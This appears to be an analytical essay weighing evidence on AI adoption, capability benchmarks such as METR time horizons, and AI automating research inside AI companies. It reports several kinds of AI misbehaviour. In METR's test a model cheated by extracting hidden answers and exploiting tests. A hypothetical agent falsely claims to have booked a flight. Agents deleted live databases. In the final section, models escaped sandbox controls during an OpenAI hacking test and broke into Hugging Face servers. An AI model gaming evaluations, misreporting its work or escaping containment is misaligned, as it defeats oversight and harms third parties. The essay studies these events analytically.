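Surveys of AI's results show less change than surveys of its use. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which only 37% of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries said AI contributed to operating profit.

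These are executives' impressions, and an executive could easily miss a gain of half a percent. Part of the period also predates the best current models. Software development is a better test, because programmers took up AI early, few regulations limit their use of it, and researchers can count what they produce.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied how AI agents affected the output of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agents led developers to write eight times as many lines of code but to publish only 30% more releases, according to *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a June 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor.

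The essay explains the gap by comparing software work to a sandwich. Developers decide what to build, write the code, and then test it and answer for it, and AI has mostly shrunk the writing in the middle. A 2019 paper cited in the essay reviewed earlier studies and found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. Even instantaneous coding would therefore have a limited effect if people kept doing the rest of the work as before. A team that spends a quarter of its time coding could finish only a third more projects in the same time. At 9% it could finish a tenth more, and at 61% about two and a half times as many.

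People may not keep checking AI's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company with a "2x" mandate for AI. Developers there submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally read before the changes become part of the program. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, and the total number rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read.

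Reviewers did not get faster, and after the mandate AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from a first human review to approval and merging. To keep up, the company relied less on human review. The share of changes that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Management at the company wanted more speed, and in little more than a year almost a third of changes went in without a colleague reading them. The company did not obviously suffer, since developers had to undo a slightly smaller share of changes than before. But developers undo a change only when somebody notices a problem, so this measure can miss a hidden security flaw. This is also only one company, in an industry where people can repair most mistakes easily. Narayanan and Kapoor write that development teams will need time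 to understand their software for as long as they remain accountable for it, but this result suggests that human review is not a fixed limit on speed.

We also can't infer from the weak effects on output which general theory is right. Narayanan and Kapoor predict them because organisations adapt slowly. People who think AI isn't very useful would predict them too. The AI Futures Project would also predict them for now, because it expects the decisive changes to begin inside AI companies and not in the average firm.

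### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Buying a sepsis tool took meetings, a large contract and staff training, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also notes that the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owners briefly took it offline, and then millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

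Figures for doctors' use of AI depend heavily on the question asked. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think even this use is sensible, because an unreliable assistant can still catch errors. Kent Applied reports Census figures showing that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, slightly more than firms in general, but that share includes clinics that use AI only for appointment letters.

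Employers are probably unaware of a lot of AI use at work. About 41% of individuals used generative AI for work at a time when only 18% of firms used AI at all. Most of this gap arises because large firms use AI more and employ more people. When Bonney and colleagues weight the firms by employment, their share rises to 32%. The remaining nine points may understate unapproved use, because not everybody at a firm that uses AI uses it themselves. According to The Tribune, about 74% of the business owners using AI in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal policy on how employees may use it.

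The AI Futures Project is right that individuals can adopt AI without their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most people use it briefly and for minor tasks, and the data on hours of use support them. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are the wrong measure, because people spend only minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon matters. It also points to press reports that the Trump administration may have taken its 2025 tariff formula from a chatbot, which the government denied. If the reports were true, a single session would have been enough to influence national trade policy.

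Both sides have a point because they are measuring different things. Hours of use are a sensible guide to labour productivity, which depends on what millions of people do all day, but a poor guide to the consequences of one important decision. If one bank in a hundred connects an untested agent to its payment system, average adoption is 1% and the effect on the economy's output is negligible, but that bank's customers could still lose their money. The boldest adopter matters when the harm follows from what the most reckless organisation does rather than from what most organisations do.

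Reckless adopters sometimes lose. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. This is good evidence against the idea that the boldest companies always determine how fast the others move. But regulators and customers could punish Cruise and Uber because the early accidents were small enough for everyone else to survive and learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge an exception for a company so powerful that it might bring down civilisation before it went out of business.

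Users who take risks with AI can also create problems for other people. In "vibe coding", somebody tells an agent what to build and doesn't check the result. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* cites a dataset in which vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of changes that humans wrote alone. The developers volunteered to log their work, so the exact figure may not apply to others. Most professional engineers supervise their agents more closely, but an attacker needs only one badly written program to get into a company's network.

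In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the three adopters that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. The AI companies already use their own newest models. The project's evidence for the other two is thin. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million between the Defense Department and four AI companies. Officials who use AI often might be letting it shape policy or just using it to edit emails, and signing a contract is an early step in adoption. Still, if these three groups are the ones that matter most, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy does not reduce the danger.

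### What slow diffusion can establish

The adoption data moderately support the economic side of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Initial use of AI is spreading within years, but deep use and measured gains lag well behind, even in software, where the obstacles are lowest. If that continues, harms that need wide adoption, such as mass unemployment or an economy so dependent on AI that nobody dares to switch it off, will come with some warning. The warning reduces the risk only if people act on it, and the state of air traffic control shows that they may not.

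Slow diffusion does little to reassure us about safety, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) don't claim otherwise. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they explain that their argument about jobs rests on the speed of diffusion, while their argument about misuse rests on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can prepare. They note that an attacker can skip organisational adoption altogether. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the labour market but thinks AI's dangers in hacking and biology justify extraordinary government measures. They consider his position coherent, though they disagree with it.

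Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about accidents draws on the same caution that slows adoption in dangerous work, so evidence that organisations are dropping their checks would count against both arguments. The arguments also share a premise. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* states openly that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The AI Futures Project rejects this premise and expects a superintelligent system to help its owners get past other obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Current adoption rates can't settle this disagreement, because they measure how quickly people take up much weaker AI.

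The data most relevant to accidents don't exist yet. Poorly supervised coding agents have deleted companies' live databases, and *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* says such cases make the news because they are rare. But the essay also says nobody can tell whether poorly supervised use of AI for high-stakes tasks is increasing, and it lists this among the most critical gaps in the data. The Census Bureau records whether a firm has used AI in the past two weeks, so a power company that let an AI system control part of the grid unsupervised would be counted the same as any other firm using AI.

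## Whether capability can be measured apart from adoption

The Census figures measure how many firms use AI, but not what the models could do for a firm that used them well. Defenders of AI-risk arguments think researchers can measure that capability by testing the models, and can consider adoption later in the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the usual tests reveal much about what AI would do in the world.

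### Capability without use

A car engine rated at 300 horsepower has that power even while the car is parked. An engineer can measure it on a test bench but can't infer it from how often the owner drives. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. It concerns what would happen under certain conditions, whether or not they ever arise.

It seems possible to measure AI capability apart from adoption. People may ignore a capable model because it costs too much, they are used to working another way, or their employer forbids it. For instance, ChatGPT's "thinking" models could solve hard problems even while hardly anyone chose them, so judging their ability by their popularity would have badly underestimated it.

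Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast also gives some support to the idea that capability can be measured apart from adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor rate the forecast better on technology than on society, so he apparently could predict how capability would develop without predicting what people would do with it. However, people probably remember the forecast because its technical predictions came true.

A sceptic could reply that there is nothing definite to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can put intelligence on a single scale, and that AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people who have AI to help them. The AI Futures Project answers with *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a parody about machines larger than humans. In the parody, a person standing on a train is larger than the train, so perhaps we should care only about how machines add to human size. The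 group adds that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who didn't know this would make terrible predictions about both.

This works when the difference is very large, but it is less useful for current models, which beat nearly everyone at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. The joke about the train also leaves out that if AI systems ever did turn on people, those people would have other AI systems to help them. But without settling what intelligence is or ranking a model against Mozart, testers can find out whether it detects a certain kind of software flaw.

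### Exams, legal work and strong AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly complain that AI tests lack construct validity, meaning that the tests don't measure what people take them to measure. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses the example of the bar exam, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of test takers. The exam rewards knowledge of the law, which language models recall well, and largely leaves out the skills lawyers use with real cases. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to grade because each request has a correct answer. Automating the preparation of legal filings would change the profession far more, but that work is hard to grade because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble professional work.

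Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in forecasting. On the prediction site Metaculus, forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. They would rather build an application and have professionals try it in realistic conditions. They say such uplift studies usually find modest benefits.

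These objections count against particular tests, but not against the idea of measuring capability. Calling the bar exam a poor measure of legal ability assumes that legal ability exists, and a better exam might measure it.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a deeper objection in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with three *AI 2027* authors. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a joint property of a system and its environment. They don't think a company could develop it in a laboratory, because the system would need real-world feedback, which would limit the pace of progress.

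Capability can be defined relative to an environment and still be separate from adoption. Engines, for example, lose power at high altitude because the air is thinner, so engineers state the test conditions. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar approach to AI, in which developers ask what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. The conditions are factors such as computing power, tools, data and expertise, not the number of firms that have adopted the model.

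The claim about feedback is harder to answer. If a system can learn a job only by doing it, somebody has to adopt an early version before the developer can build a good one, so slow adoption also slows capability. Self-driving cars were like this. Programming has mostly been different, because a computer can check whether code works, so a model can practise without customers. Capability can get furthest ahead of adoption in work where a machine can check the answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), training by trial and error has driven gains in coding and mathematics because answers there can be checked, but it is harder to apply to work like choosing a research direction.

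### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, is the best-known attempt to put AI capability on a meaningful scale. It introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its more than one hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times gives the length of each task. AI agents then attempt every task about six times, using tools to run code, and a program checks the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success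 from the length of the task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve uses the logarithm of the time, which gives this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model has a one-half chance of success), and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when (*t*/*h*)^β equals one quarter. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

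The same curve would put its 99% horizon at only about 7 minutes. That figure illustrates the formula and isn't a measurement, since METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. But it suggests how much the horizon depends on the success rate someone needs. A thief who can retry without getting caught may accept 50% or much less, whereas a hospital might find even 99% too low.

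A 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that can have very different success rates. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even many attempts at each task might therefore not get it much beyond two thirds of them, whereas ten attempts would almost guarantee a success on any task if each attempt had an independent 50% chance.

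METR also warns that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI works for 12 hours, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It doesn't mean that AI can do a day and a half of an experienced employee's work either. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so they are more like new hires or freelancers.

### Longer horizons and a model that cheated

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America now gives a doubling time of four months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for some well-known models.

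| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Behind the original ChatGPT | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The trend is far too large to be an artefact of a few odd tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite and re-estimated 14 models, the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. But the estimates for recent models are very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

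The next month, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted work containing an exploit that revealed the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
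|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, this scoring decision makes a difference of about a year and a half of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before METR published it, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

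METR's usual rule makes sense for an employer, because a programmer who steals the answers hasn't done the job. But it could hide the result most relevant to someone worried about AI, because a model that breaks into the software around a test has shown some ability to break into software, even though it failed the test.

METR has since moved towards longer, messier tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks, including a constrained version of an AI research competition. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the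 more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

### The same technology at work

Field studies measure what happens when people use AI for their own work. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

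At about the same time, METR estimated that OpenAI's model o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The two results are compatible. The developers in the trial were fast because they already knew their code, and they cared about unwritten standards. The model had none of this tacit knowledge, whereas in METR's time-horizon tasks, the people knew little more about the project than the model did.

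The slowdown finding is out of date, since it concerned the tools of early 2025. METR started a follow-up with newer tools and reported early in 2026 that developers from the original trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, although the margin of error still included a slowdown. METR did not trust this estimate. Many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, or held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the study probably missed some of the largest gains. Adoption had made capability harder to measure, because the experiment needed people who were willing to work without AI.

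AI companies can also track how often agents succeed on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are big improvements in seven months, but they are far below what METR's chart might suggest.

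In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate 80% time horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already adjusts for unclear or impossible instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of this gap comes from timing different people. Naam notes that an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR measures. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold, which is roughly seven or eight months of progress at the recent rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. A constant difference in speed between experts and other programmers can't explain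 the slower growth, because it wouldn't change the growth rate.

One possible explanation is that researchers gave agents harder work as they came to trust them. Success on tasks of a given length would then rise more slowly than capability. Field data are realistic, but they generally mix what a model can do with what people choose to ask of it.

### When a test score is too low or too high

A test result is a lower bound on capability when testers haven't found the best way to use the model. They may have written poor instructions, provided the wrong tools or allowed too little computing time. Goemans and colleagues point out that outsiders can often make such improvements cheaply after release, and that developers can't anticipate them all. They cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in 2025, and a small open model that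 matched larger reasoning models, including o3-mini, when its attempts were combined in a better way.

The software around a model can greatly affect how well it performs. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that test how efficiently AI learns new skills. The model scored 62.7% with the neutral software that the benchmark's organisers provide, and 99.9% with specialised software that rival developers can't use. Someone who saw only the neutral score would have badly underestimated what the model could do with OpenAI's help. But the specialised software may help little with work other than puzzles.

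A model can also score low because its developer has set it to refuse some tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel 2026) describes a benchmark of long professional tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, safety filters lowered the scores of both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The filters took effect in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first when those areas are excluded. People worry most about misuse in these same areas, so the scores are weak evidence of what a criminal who got round the filters could do.

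Tests overstate capability when they leave out what makes real work difficult. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and ordinary work. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejects human time as a measure of difficulty altogether. He has a point, since some tasks take people a long time only because they are tedious. METR tries to exclude the most obvious cases, and would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

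Lenient grading also makes AI look more capable than it is. Programs that grade code usually check only whether it passes a set of tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark, because of poor quality or broken conventions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index Anthropic uses to track its own models covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement.

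Legal work illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint especially well. More than three years after GPT-4 passed the bar exam, every model scored zero on the legal tasks in the SemiAnalysis benchmark. Those scores aren't very informative either, because a model that nearly succeeds gets the same zero as one that fails completely.

How these flaws affect an estimate of risk depends on the harm. A hacker can often tell immediately whether an attack worked, may be able to try again, and doesn't care whether the code is tidy. A clean test with automatic scoring is therefore a better guide to some kinds of hacking than to running a law firm. Simulated computer networks and experiments with novices in biology laboratories can bring tests closer still to the harms people fear. A high score on coding tasks is weak evidence that an AI could carry out a plan that depends on persuading officials or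 keeping a conspiracy together.

### Agreement about benchmarks

Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors in November 2025. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The two sides largely agreed about the next few years but disagreed sharply about the long run.

Both sides expected most existing benchmarks to "saturate" soon, meaning that AI would match or beat expert humans on them. They thought this might happen by 2027 or 2028 to every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and even to ARC-AGI-3. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, so this prediction looks good if one accepts the score with the specialised software.

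They also agreed that AI might still be unreliable at ordinary tasks. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI couldn't dependably book a flight to Paris on a normal website. Their main reason was the long tail of rare errors. A human travel agent might choose a flight you dislike, but wouldn't send you to London by accident. An AI system might do well on average but occasionally get lost on the website, fail to book a flight and then claim that it had booked one.

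OpenAI has since built its own test of everyday tasks. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports 80% for GPT-6 Astra and 49.3% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is fast progress, but it can't refute the joint statement, which predicted that AI would do well on benchmark versions of everyday tasks and expressed uncertainty only about the real ones.

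The two sides still disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor say that saturating a coding benchmark wouldn't show that AI can replace software engineers, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is an important gap between scores and usefulness, but treats it as smaller. It uses two sets of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. METR's time horizons rely heavily on both.

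*AI 2027*'s case is stronger here than it would be for law, because these tests cover some of the work AI companies do. How much stronger depends on how much of that work resembles the tests. OpenAI's figures suggest agents are good at some parts of it and poor at others. Working on their own, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

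## Harm that arises inside AI companies before a product is released

AI companies use their newest models for their own research before customers can buy them, and test them for dangerous abilities even earlier. These companies are therefore a hard case for the thesis of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that risks come from deploying AI, not from developing it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can worry less about how fast capabilities grow, because a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effects and people can intervene at many points along it.

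Whether the claim is right depends on what counts as deployment. If deployment means releasing a product, one serious accident inside a laboratory would refute the claim. If it also includes a company's internal use of a model, almost nothing could refute the claim, but it becomes much less comforting. Customers and regulators can't intervene in something they haven't heard about, so only the company's own staff could prevent the harm.

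Harm could begin inside a company if its models speed up AI research so much that far more capable systems arrive before anyone is ready. A model could also do damage directly while the company is still training or testing it.

### AI companies as their own first customers

The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to face almost none of the usual obstacles to adopting AI. Few regulations apply to them, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and nothing in particular stops them from switching to the latest model straight away.

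Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supports this with internal figures. Before the company launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of it. At that time, only about one US firm in five used AI at all.

Anthropic has since tried to measure research as well as code. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, meaning AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least at level 3, where AI does large chunks under close direction. None was at level 5, where AI works with no human involvement.

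Anthropic produced all these figures itself. It sells Claude and wants governments to take rapid progress seriously, so it has two reasons to prefer large numbers. To its credit, it points out many of the weaknesses in its evidence.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
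| Research staff's estimates of their output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | 4 times as much (median of 130 people) | Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower |
| Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks, May 2026 | 76%, up 50 points in six months | A Claude model judges success |
| Speed-up of a program that trains a small AI model | 52-fold in April 2026, 3-fold in May 2025 | The result depends on how inefficient the program was to begin with |
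| Research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | AI models rate the work |

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR doubts that staff surveys can give calibrated answers about how much AI speeds up their work. The developers in METR's own 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

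The index has further problems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements. The jump from under 1% to 26% may also look more abrupt than the underlying change. If a lot of the work was just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised much of it to that level at once.

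### Why more code hasn't doubled the speed of research

Anthropic explains the gap between code and progress with Amdahl's law, the same rule that limits how much faster a software team gets when only its coding speeds up. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

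If the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of research time and now took none, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Even if AI were infinitely fast, it would have to do half of the work to double the speed of research. If AI did 80% of the work four times faster, research would go 2.5 times as fast.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document for a model it launched in September 2026, reported no sustained doubling of research speed. This suggests that research sped up much less than the eightfold rise in code might imply. But doubling is a high threshold, and research could become 50% faster, which would be remarkable in most industries, without reaching it.

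Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. Computing power is another likely limit, since an experiment that Claude can write in minutes still has to run on chips. In its essay, Anthropic predicts that the supply of computing power and gains in efficiency will determine how fast research moves, even if AI one day does all of it.

Choosing what to study may be harder to speed up than either. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment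 themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, got a less favorable result. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but together with Anthropic's experiment they suggest that agents do very well when they can measure their progress with a number, and much worse when an expert has to judge the answer.

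Anthropic has also tried to test judgement separately. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choices. It judged Claude Mythos Preview's answer better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know at the time which of their turns are wrong, which limits how useful a model that spots them can be. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the researcher would still choose better more often than the model.

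The two sides disagree about how much this missing judgement matters. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, it says, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which is the kind of work Claude does well. Narayanan and Kapoor think the field still has many fundamental problems to solve and may be unusually bad at finding new approaches. Both could be right, and automation would then bring fast progress with current methods until those methods reached their limits and progress stopped.

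### When faster research feeds on itself

A one-off gain in speed is different from a gain that keeps growing. Suppose each doubling of AI capability makes research *f* times as fast, but the next doubling needs *g* times as much research because the easy discoveries are gone. Each doubling then takes *g*/*f* times as long as the one before.

| Invented values | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
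|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 1.5, *g* = 1.3 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.0 months |
| *f* = 1.3, *g* = 1.5 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 16.0 months |

AI helps with the research in both rows, but progress speeds up in one and slows down in the other. Taken literally, the accelerating case would fit infinitely many doublings into seven and a half years, so a shortage of chips or some other limit would have to end the acceleration. Anthropic's figures for code and for work that Claude leads don't show which case applies, because they don't measure how much harder the next discovery has become.

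In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, without a single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project accepts this and says its own model has no sudden jumps either, but it points out that a continuous curve can still be very steep, like the face of Mount Everest. The two sides therefore disagree about how steep the curve gets. In its review, METR makes a related criticism, that Anthropic overlooked in its risk argument the chance of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. The lack of any level 5 work is thus only weak reassurance about the pace.

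In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose collecting better evidence, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. A company that was replacing researchers with AI would probably spend a growing share of its budget on computing, but so would a company that was only training larger models. This measure would therefore need to be used alongside others.

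Chan and colleagues also ask whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Anthropic provides one small piece of evidence. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research that AI itself was driving, safety's share was about 12%.

### Whether self-improvement could overcome outside obstacles

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement would produce superintelligence even if it happened. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and that people should keep them there. Repeatedly redesigning itself would not give an AI access to a bank or the results of a drug trial. But the AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent system to get its owners past such limits.

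On this point Anthropic is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than one might expect. Its essay says more intelligence can't reveal a drug's effects over decades of use, or bring an election forward when a constitution fixes the date. Anthropic expects that such bottlenecks would still set the pace of change for most people.

These examples are convincing, but they concern delays to benefits, and someone planning harm does not have to wait for a drug trial. The limits that matter most for safety are permissions, which people can be persuaded to grant, and technical barriers, such as the one between a test machine and the internet. A more capable system might get through a technical barrier without anyone's permission.

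Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives. This is also hard to reconcile with their argument, because if the important limits were external, self-improvement would barely affect their thesis. Perhaps they mean that such a surprise would show they had misunderstood AI more generally, since they say elsewhere in the guide that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale.

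### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that catastrophic accidents are unlikely because organisations try a system in minor roles first, so a system that misbehaves will fail while little is at stake. Their argument doesn't depend on research being slow. By this reasoning, a laboratory test ought to be the safest place for a system to fail.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using a set of difficult problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran code on dozens of its servers, and took a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

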